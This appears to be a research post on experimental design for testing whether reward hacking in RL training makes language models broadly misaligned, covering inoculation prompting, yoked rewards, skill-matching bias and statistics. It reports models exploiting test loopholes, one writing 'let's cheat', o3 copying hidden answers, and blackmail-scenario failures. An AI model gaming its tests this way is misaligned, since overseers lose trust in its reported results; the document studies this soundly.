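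On the same measure, without the blackmail scenario, hacking raised the ordinary models' score only from 0.265 to 0.298, which left little for inoculation to prevent. Jose and Stastny also do not report a test of inoculated against uninoculated hackers that treats each run as one observation. The comparison is well designed for ruling out reward-curve explanations, but its evidence so far rests on small differences.

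### Why inoculation is an imperfect control

Jose and Stastny note that inoculation, which gives a model permission to hack, may change the answers the model learns from and make it start hacking sooner. A model that hacks more often from the first step has less to learn, so the effective-training explanation becomes possible again.

The minimum KL distance needed to change the pass rate gives a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose the ordinary prompt leads to exploits in 1% of answers at the start, and the inoculated prompt in 50%. To reach 99%, the first model has to move at least 4.5 and the second at least 1.6, measured as KL(π₀‖π), or 4.5 and 0.6 measured as KL(π‖π₀). The inoculated run also skips the early stage in which a rare exploit stands out among failures. Its model might therefore stay better behaved simply because training changed it less.

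The models trained on documents provide some evidence that an early start to hacking is not protective in itself. They also started hacking early, yet they ended up more misaligned than the ordinary models. This isn't a clean test, because the documents changed the models in other ways before reinforcement learning began. A better test would compare the inoculated and uninoculated arms at the same KL distance, measured on ordinary prompts.

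Riché and Warncke (2026) raise another objection in their post *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*. A model may learn to behave in a certain way only when it sees the training prompt. If so, a good score without the prompt doesn't show that the model's general dispositions survived training, because the bad behaviour might return with the prompt or anything that resembles it.

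This would also weaken the case against reward-curve explanations. If the model's outputs changed a lot under the training prompt but very little elsewhere, it could have scored better because it changed less on ordinary prompts. However, the uninoculated hackers also trained under a distinctive prompt, which listed the hacks. Their misalignment still appeared in unrelated scenarios, so in their case a distinctive prompt alone was not enough to confine the effects of training.

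To help settle the matter, the experimenter can also put the inoculation prompt back and repeat the misalignment tests to see whether misconduct returns. Another option is to train an arm with an irrelevant extra sentence in the prompt, such as the name of the server, and remove that sentence after training. If that arm behaved as well as the inoculated one, the link between misconduct and the training prompt would explain the result without the permission to hack.

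The benefit of inoculation has also been hard to reproduce. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable improvement in their open models. Many of those models showed little misalignment to begin with, and scores varied widely between seeds, so a moderate benefit would have been difficult to detect. The effect may also depend on the model or on the wording of the prompt.

*Steering RL Training* tested the narrower question of whether inoculated models stop hacking once the prompt is removed. Some did, but others had almost fully learned to hack without it. The most protective prompt combined an instruction to pass the tests with an explanation of the loophole, and it also reduced coding performance the most. An inoculated arm can therefore differ from an ordinary hackable arm in coding skill as well as in how the model interprets the exploit.

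### Hacking without broader misalignment

In other experiments in 2026, two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, learned to hack frequently in varied coding environments. Their training included no documents or prompts that revealed the exploits and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before exploiting a test. Yet both models showed almost no broader misalignment on tests of behaviors such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. The one exception was the blackmail scenario, which Kimi K2.5 had also sometimes failed before training.

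Misalignment scores also hardly changed when models that had already learned to hack were trained under the opposite of inoculation, a new prompt that condemned hacking as evil and forbade it. Reward dropped briefly, then recovered as the models returned to hacking.

These results count against any simple version of the competing explanations. The models had adopted rewarded exploits and had been free to drift, so neither rewarded cheating nor a burst of learning signal reliably damages a model's behaviour elsewhere. Both models do become broadly misaligned when researchers fine-tune them on examples of insecure code. In these runs, they may have learned programming tricks without connecting them to bad conduct in general. But when every arm scores near zero, the test is of little use for comparing explanations, and a sensitive measure of lying might still have found a difference.

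### Giving one run another run's rewards

None of these controls matches the reward curve throughout training, but a yoked-reward arm could. The name comes from learning experiments in which one animal's actions determine when both animals receive food, so the second gets the same rewards without earning them in the same way. The GRPO version described here is a proposal.

The experimenter first trains a hackable run and records how many answers in each group earned reward. They then train a second copy of the starting model in the patched environment, using the same tasks in the same order. In each group, the program rewards the recorded number of answers, choosing those that pass the largest share of hidden tests and breaking ties at random.

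Suppose 10 of 16 answers earned reward in one of the hackable run's groups. The program then rewards the best 10 answers in the corresponding group of the yoked run. In both groups, the average reward is 0.625, the variance is 0.234, and the advantages are 0.375 for a rewarded answer and −0.625 for the others. The two runs therefore have the same reward curve and the same share of informative groups, and they saturate at the same step, but Bottman and Oblomkov's lottery control matches the average reward only at the start.

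If honesty fell equally far in both the hackable and yoked runs, the pattern of rewards would be enough to explain the loss without rewarded cheating. If it fell only in the hackable run, reward variance would be an unlikely cause. But skill could still explain the difference, because the yoked model learns to write better programs while the hackable-run model learns to avoid writing them.

A drawback of this design is that it rewards faulty programs. If only three of the 16 programs in the yoked group are correct, seven faulty ones also earn reward, and those count as exploits under the definition used here. The model can't learn a reliable trick from them, but it may learn that careless work is good enough. As the hackable run approaches saturation, the yoked run has to reward nearly every program.

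Yoking in the other direction avoids this. The experimenter records the number of correct answers in each group of a patched run and rewards at most that many in the matching group of the hackable run. If the patched group had two correct answers and the hackable group has nine that pass, by honest work or by an exploit, the program rewards two of the nine, chosen at random. Failing answers earn no reward. This keeps the hackable run close to the patched run's slower reward curve, except when a hackable group has fewer passing answers than the patched group had correct ones.

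The cap also slows the spread of the exploit. With two rewards among nine passing answers, the average advantage of a passing answer is 0.10, compared with 0.44 when all nine earn reward. The hackable run may need more steps before it cheats consistently. If it never does, a null result would be weak evidence about value selection. Running both versions would show whether the conclusion depends on which arm supplies the reward curve.

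Neither version holds the distance from the starting model constant. Identical advantages can move two models by different amounts, because updates that always reward the same trick add up, while updates that reward varied programs partly cancel out. The experimenter would still have to measure KL distance and skill in every run.

### What each control holds equal

The table also includes the lottery control and Khursheed and colleagues' ordinary bug-fixing control. Each entry assumes that the arms share a starting model and training algorithm.

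| Control | What it equalises | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Patched environment | Programming problems and number of steps | Skill, reward variance, distance moved, refusals and any loophole the patch missed |
| Penalty for exploits | Problems and access to the exploit | Skill, reward variance, distance moved and the monitor's mistakes |
| Screening of exploits | Problems and access to the exploit | Skill, number of answers per update and behaviour that accompanies exploits |
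| Gameable and non-gameable users in one run | The model, its updates and its overall change | Content of the messages, reward variance for each kind of user and spread of dishonesty between them |
| Permission for the same act | Tasks, tools and the reward for each action | How often the model chooses the act, and therefore its reward curve |
| Inoculation prompting | Problems, loophole and the reward for an exploit | Speed of hacking, distance moved, skill and dependence on the training prompt |
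| Lottery | Average reward at the start | Skill, later rewards and distance moved |
| Ordinary bug-fixing | Number of steps | Type of task, skill, reward variance, distance moved and undetected exploits |
| Yoked rewards (from hackable to patched run) | Number of rewarded answers in every group, and so the reward curve and variance | Skill, distance moved, refusals and the effect of rewarding faulty programs |

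## Comparing the runs at equal skill

Almost all of these controls let skill differ between the arms, so an experimenter may want to equalise it in another way. They can pick checkpoints with the same honest solve rate, test only on questions both models can answer, train both arms further on the same clean tasks, or start from a model that has little left to learn. All four methods leave something else unequal, and selecting runs by a skill that the loophole has already changed can make the models appear to differ in honesty when they don't.

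### How matching can create a false gap

Suppose the loophole has no effect on honesty. By chance, half of the runs in each arm turn out careful and half careless. Careful runs are more honest and learn more, while the loophole lowers skill by ten points in every run that has it.

| Type of run | Honest solve rate, hackable arm | Honest solve rate, unhackable arm | Honesty in either arm |
|---|---|---|---|
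| Careful | 20% | 30% | 80% |
| Careless | 10% | 20% | 60% |

Both arms average 70% honesty, so comparing them without matching on skill gives the right answer, that the loophole doesn't affect honesty. Matching the arms at 20% skill compares careful hackable runs with careless unhackable ones, which makes the loophole seem to raise honesty by 20 points. An error in this direction could hide a real loss of honesty. If the careful runs were the less honest ones, the same match would make a harmless loophole look harmful.

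Controlling for skill in a regression gives the same wrong answer. Within each arm, 10 more points of skill are associated with 20 more points of honesty. The hackable arm averages 10 points less skill but is just as honest, so the regression estimates that the loophole adds 20 points of honesty.

In general,

apparent gap = τ + g × (u_H − u_U).

Here τ is the loophole's real effect, g is the difference in honesty between careful and careless runs, and u_H and u_U are the shares of careful runs among the matched hackable and unhackable runs. Random assignment makes the two shares equal on average, but matching at 20% skill makes u_H = 1 and u_U = 0, which gives 0 + 20 × (1 − 0) = 20.

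Comparing the runs at equal skill is what statisticians call post-treatment conditioning, which means selecting on or adjusting for a variable that the treatment may have changed. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, found it in 35 of 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals. They show that the resulting bias can be any size and in either direction.

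To demonstrate this, they also ran an experiment in which about 1,200 people read a short biography of a judge, and half of them also learned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.214 points on a four-point scale. When the researchers controlled for how far each person's politics seemed to be from the judge's, the effect shrank to 0.057 and was no longer significant. Among people who felt politically close to her, the endorsement appeared to raise support by 0.257.

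That reversal occurred because selecting on perceived closeness put different people into the two groups. The endorsement didn't change their politics, but it made the judge look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading about it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading about it.

Finding no significant difference in skill between the arms would not make matching safe, because a test on a handful of runs would miss most real differences. Even if the loophole left average skill unchanged, it could raise skill in some runs and lower it in others, so equally skilled runs from the two arms could still be of different types.

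### Checkpoints with the same honest solve rate

Checkpoint matching is safer if it keeps every run. In the example, careless hackable runs never reach 20%, so matching at that level drops them. But if the starting model solves 5% of tasks, every run passes through 10%. The experimenter can stop each run there and compare the full arms, which still contain equal numbers of careful and careless runs. Random assignment then protects the comparison, because stopping at 10% excludes no runs.

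Hackable and unhackable runs compared at equal skill still differ in how much training they needed to get there. If the hackable runs take 150 steps to reach a 10% score and the unhackable runs take 40, the hackable models may have moved much further from the starting model in KL distance. They have also had longer to practise exploits, so the comparison can't separate the effect of value selection from the effect of the amount of effective training.

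Measurement error can also make two checkpoints look equally skilled when they aren't. On 100 tasks, a solve rate of 20% has a standard error of four percentage points. If a run hovers around 15% and the experimenter picks the checkpoint that scores 20%, chance probably raised that score. Measuring the checkpoint's skill again on a different set of tasks would reveal this.

### Questions both models can answer

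Restricting the honesty test to known questions removes many errors that could pass for lies, but the choice of questions can introduce the same bias as the choice of runs. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which researchers emailed American election officials about voter identification laws, using either Latino or non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The researchers then compared how friendly the replies were, but an official who would answer only an email with a white name can appear in only one group of replies.

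If the experimenter tests each model on the questions it knows, the models' lying rates can also differ because the question sets differ. Suppose both models know 40 easy questions and the unhackable model also knows 20 harder ones. Both lie on 10% of the easy questions, and the unhackable model lies on 40% of the harder ones. The unhackable model then tells 12 lies in 60 answers, or 20%, while the hackable model tells 4 in 40, or 10%, even though their rates on the 40 shared questions are the same.

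Medical researchers have a similar problem when some patients die before the outcome can be measured. *Estimating the palliative effect of percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy in an observational registry*, a study of feeding tubes, defines its effect only for patients who would survive both with and without a tube. Researchers can't directly observe who those patients are, because each patient either gets the tube or doesn't. An experimenter comparing two language models has an advantage because both models can answer the same question.

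With many runs, however, keeping only the questions that every run knows the answer to may leave few questions. If each of ten runs independently knew an answer with probability 0.9, all ten would know it only 35% of the time. The remaining questions would also be the easy ones, on which models may have less reason to lie. This method equalises only knowledge of the selected facts, so the runs can still differ in programming skill, distance from the starting model and willingness to answer.

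### More training on the same clean tasks

The experimenter can also close the skill gap by training both arms further, after the main runs, on the same problems with no loophole. Training both for the same number of steps may leave the hackable arm less skilled. Training each until it reaches a set solve rate equalises skill but gives the hackable arm more practice.

If an honesty gap persists after the hackable arm has caught up in skill, a current lack of skill can't be the cause. If the gap disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the extra training might have restored honesty directly or overwritten whatever the exploits had taught. The experimenter can then reopen the loophole and count exploits. If the model immediately cheats again, the clean training hasn't erased that habit, though the model's dispositions elsewhere may still have changed.

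Clean training may also change honesty for reasons unrelated to skill. In Khursheed and colleagues' control, for instance, lying rose after ordinary bug-fixing. An experimenter who attributes a change in the gap to skill must assume that any other effects of clean training are the same in both arms. This assumption is doubtful if one arm needs twice as much clean training. Adding practice on unrelated clean tasks to the shorter runs would at least equalise the number of steps.

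### A starting model with little left to learn

If the starting model already solves 95% of the training problems, the unhackable arm can gain at most five percentage points, so learning that happens in only one arm can't create a large skill gap. The experimenter can produce such a model by training on the clean environment until the solve rate levels off. Bottman and Oblomkov's sharpened models partly meet this condition, but they still had room to improve.

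This method doesn't stop the hackable arm from losing skill. It also weakens the incentive to cheat, because an exploit has far less advantage over correct solutions than over failures. The hackable runs may never start using the exploit, and if neither arm cheats, comparing them can't test value selection.

Making the exploit earn more than a correct solution would help, but it would also change the rewards that the experiment is meant to hold fixed. The learning signal may still differ between the arms, since exploits that raise the pass rate from 95% to nearly 100% leave few informative groups. A result from a model that can solve nearly every task may also not apply to models that cheat because they can't solve the tasks they are given.

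### What statistical adjustment assumes

When the runs are already finished, an experimenter can try to estimate the controlled direct effect, which is the effect the loophole would have if every run had the same skill. *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2016) recommends this quantity for ruling out competing explanations and describes a way to estimate it.

The method, called sequential g-estimation, has two steps. The first is to estimate how much skill changes honesty, using a regression that includes the arm and any other causes of both skill and honesty. The second is to subtract skill's contribution from each run's honesty score and compare the arms again. Suppose the hackable arm averages 62% honesty and 15% skill, the unhackable arm averages 72% and 25%, and each point of skill adds half a point of honesty. Raising the hackable arm to 25% skill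 would add five points to its honesty, so five points of the original ten-point gap remain as the direct effect.

This works only if the regression includes every common cause of skill and honesty. Carefulness is one such cause, and training logs don't record it. The usual regression also assumes that the effect of skill doesn't depend on other things that happened during training, such as how early the model began to cheat.

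In the invented example, the arm and the type of run completely determine skill, so a regression could not separate the effect of skill from theirs, even with a perfect measure of carefulness. A real data set would have some separate variation in skill, but ten runs provide very little information for a regression with several variables. To estimate the effect of skill, the experimenter has to vary it independently of the loophole.

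In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a different approach, principal stratification, which groups units by what would happen to them under both treatments. In the example, a careful run has skill of 20% with the loophole and 30% without it, and a careless run has 10% and 20%. These pairs describe the run before anyone assigns it to an arm, so the groups can play the same role as characteristics measured before treatment, as *Hard, harder, hardest* explains. Comparing runs within each group gives 80% in both arms for careful runs and 60% in both arms for careless runs.

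This comparison is unbiased, but it does not compare the runs at equal skill, because no group in the example has the same skill in both arms. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* raises a related objection in medicine, that the relevant group is unknown and may be small or empty. Identifying it also requires assumptions about what would have happened to the same patient under both treatments, which no real experiment can test.

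Training the same random seed in both arms may not solve this problem, even though the experimenter then sees both outcomes. The two runs start to produce different answers soon after their rewards first differ, so a seed that gives a careful run in one arm may give a careless run in the other. Selecting seeds with equal final skill would then pair careful hackable runs with careless unhackable ones again. It is better to measure traits before the loophole can affect them. For example, the experimenter could prepare several starting models, measure their skill and honesty, and train each one in both arms.

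### Why each run counts once

The example also shows how much pooling test questions can understate the variation between runs. With three runs per arm and 1,000 questions per run, pooling gives the honesty gap a standard error of about 1.2 points. But runs differ by 20 points depending on whether they are careful, so the true standard error is about 8.2 points. Chance would produce a gap of at least 13 points in 22% of such experiments, and each of those gaps would look like overwhelming evidence in the pooled analysis.

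The experimenter assigns the loophole to whole runs, so the run is the unit of analysis. When both arms have the same number of runs, swapping the arms in the most extreme division gives an equally extreme difference in the opposite direction. The smallest two-sided p-value in an exact permutation test is therefore two divided by the number of ways to divide the runs between the arms.

| Runs per arm | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
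|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

With three runs per arm, a comparison can't reach the usual 0.05 significance threshold even if every hackable run is less honest than every unhackable one. With five per arm, the same complete separation gives p = 0.008. Jose and Stastny found complete separation between two sets of models that had learned to hack. The four they had first trained on synthetic documents scored 0.37–0.55 for misalignment, and the five without that training scored 0.25–0.36 (p = 0.008).

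Testing many checkpoints or honesty measures quickly reduces this precision. If an experimenter runs ten tests and multiplies each p-value by ten to correct for that, the smallest corrected p-value possible with five runs per arm is 0.08. A single main comparison chosen in advance doesn't need this correction.

### Two sibling models and the attempt to rule out capability

Comparisons of finished models usually have only one model on each side. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that use software tools, such as searching logs and speeding up a program. The tasks can be solved honestly but offer shortcuts, such as reading a leftover file that contains the answers. Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero to see whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to take these shortcuts. The two models share an architecture and pretraining,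 but V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning.

V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of episodes and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Their success rates were 77.8% and 81.2%, but these don't rule out lower skill as the cause of R1-Zero's higher exploit rate, because an episode can count as both successful and exploitative. In one recorded case, OpenAI's o3 copied the answers from a hidden index and still passed. R1-Zero succeeded without an exploit in 67.3% of episodes if all its exploits passed, and in 81.2% if none did. For V3 the range is 77.2–77.8%. Because R1-Zero's range contains V3's, the published rates don't show which model was better at solving tasks without exploits.

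The benchmark also has a hardened environment that blocks most exploits, so the success rate there would be closer to an honest solve rate. The paper reports these results only as averages over all models. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of episodes, and success fell from 83.2% to 82.8%. Separate figures for V3 and R1-Zero would make the comparison much more informative.

A second experiment made the tasks harder, with more data and tighter limits. The median honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23, and exploit rates rose in all 13 models, to 3.9% for V3 and 22.3% for R1-Zero. Difficulty therefore probably affects how often a given model hacks, so differences in skill could too. But the harder tasks also contain more decoy files, which the hardened environment removes as a possible source of leaks, and these may have prompted some of the additional exploits.

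These results make it less likely that R1-Zero cheated more simply because it was less skilled at the tasks. V3 cheated less on the hard tasks than R1-Zero did on the standard ones. If low skill alone explained this, and both models reacted to difficulty in the same way, R1-Zero would have to find the standard tasks harder than V3 found the hard ones. Its success rate gives little sign of that. R1-Zero may instead be better at finding exploits, which is also a difference in capability.

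The comparison can't show that reinforcement learning was responsible. The gap may instead exist because V3's training on examples taught it to follow instructions conventionally. Testing the base model they share would help settle this. Thaman acknowledges that the comparison is observational, that all of the later training differs and that the results don't rule out capability as the explanation. Comparisons within other companies' models point the same way, but those models differ in even more respects. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had nearly equal success rates (88.5% and 87.9%) but exploit rates of 0% and 11.8%, even though Thaman describes both as trained partly with reinforcement learning.

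The reported p < 0.005 comes from treating episodes as independent observations. It supports a difference between these two models, but it doesn't measure how much the result would vary if DeepSeek trained each model again. A permutation test with one model on each side always gives p = 1.

V3's reported exploit rates, which range from 0.4% to 0.8% across the four kinds of task, also don't fit the sample sizes. A nonzero rate of 0.4% requires more than 200 observations. The paper describes ten instances per kind of task, or 60 observations if each of the six steps counts separately, plus at most 35 chains of tasks shared among all four kinds. Even one exploit in 95 observations would be a rate of 1.1%. The detailed rates need an explanation before anyone relies on them, although the overall gap is too large to be explained by this problem alone.

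### A design that crosses exploit pay with skill

An experimenter who can train new models can set skill directly. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, similarly control what respondents know. In their example, respondents judge a possible Supreme Court nominee whose race the researchers vary at random. The researchers also tell some respondents, chosen at random, the nominee's party, while the others have to guess it. If race matters less once people know the party, assumptions about party help to explain the effect of race. Likewise, if the reward for exploits matters less once skill is fixed, differences in skill help to explain the effect of that reward.

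The following design is a proposal. It begins with 24 runs from one starting model, eight in each of three arms with the same programming problems:

- In the paid arm, the loophole is open and exploits earn full reward.
- In the unpaid arm, the loophole is open, but a checker gives exploits the same reward as failed programs.
- In the yoked arm, the loophole is closed, and each run gets the reward pattern recorded in a partner run from the paid arm.

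The experimenter then makes three copies of each final model and trains every copy for another 200 steps without a loophole. One copy trains only on tasks unrelated to programming, which should leave its programming skill roughly unchanged. The other two train on programming until one solves 40% of new problems honestly and the other solves 60%, then spend their remaining steps on the unrelated tasks. Pilot runs should confirm that 40% is above the skill of every model at the end of the first stage and that 60% is achievable. A copy that misses its target stays in the analysis, because dropping it would bring back the selection problem.

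The main outcome is the share of questions on which a model contradicts its own neutral answer, with errors and refusals counted separately. The experimenter measures this share, and a forced-choice version of it, before and after the extra training. The experimenter should also log the honest solve rate on two separate sets of problems, the reward variance within groups, and the KL distance on ordinary prompts. At the end, the experimenter reopens the loophole to see whether the models still cheat.

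| Explanation | Paid against unpaid, skill left alone | Paid against unpaid, at 40% and 60% skill | Yoked arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value selection | Paid models lie more | The gap remains | Close to unpaid |
| Skill | The less skilled arm looks less honest | The gap disappears | Honesty follows its own solve rate |
| Reward variance | Paid models lie more if their rewards varied more | The gap remains | Close to paid |
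| Effective training | The arm that moved further lies more | The gap follows distance, not skill | Honesty follows its own distance |
| Refusals | The arm that answers more tells more lies | The gap disappears under forced choice | Lies follow its own refusal rate |

Suppose models from hackable runs lie 12 percentage points more often than models from unhackable runs when skill is allowed to vary, and seven points more often when skill is held at either 40% or 60%. The five-point difference between these gaps is what Acharya and colleagues call the eliminated effect. It may arise because the loophole lowers skill, or because the loophole increases lying more at some skill levels than at others, and the design can't fully separate the two. Using two skill targets helps, since a gap of seven points at 40% and one point at 60% would show that the loophole's effect on lying depends on skill.

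The copy that practises only unrelated tasks helps test whether extra training alone shrinks the gap. If its gap also shrinks from 12 points to seven, the extra training has probably weakened the effect, and catching up in skill need not explain the change. This check is imperfect because programming practice may change honesty in ways that other practice doesn't.

The three copies of a model share its first stage, so they don't count as independent runs. At each skill level, the test compares eight rewarded models with eight unrewarded ones. Comparing the rewarded and yoked arms requires more runs, because each yoked run depends on its partner and the test may swap labels only within pairs. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.06 with five pairs and 0.008 with eight.

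The targets equalise skill only at the time of the honesty test. If cheating earned more reward than honest work early in training because the models had low skill, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's logic task, the resulting loss of honesty could persist once they solve 60% of the problems. The experimenter can check this by repeating the first stage with a starting model that already solves 60%. If the models rewarded for cheating still learn to exploit the loophole but the honesty gap no longer appears, low skill at the start probably contributed to the original gap.
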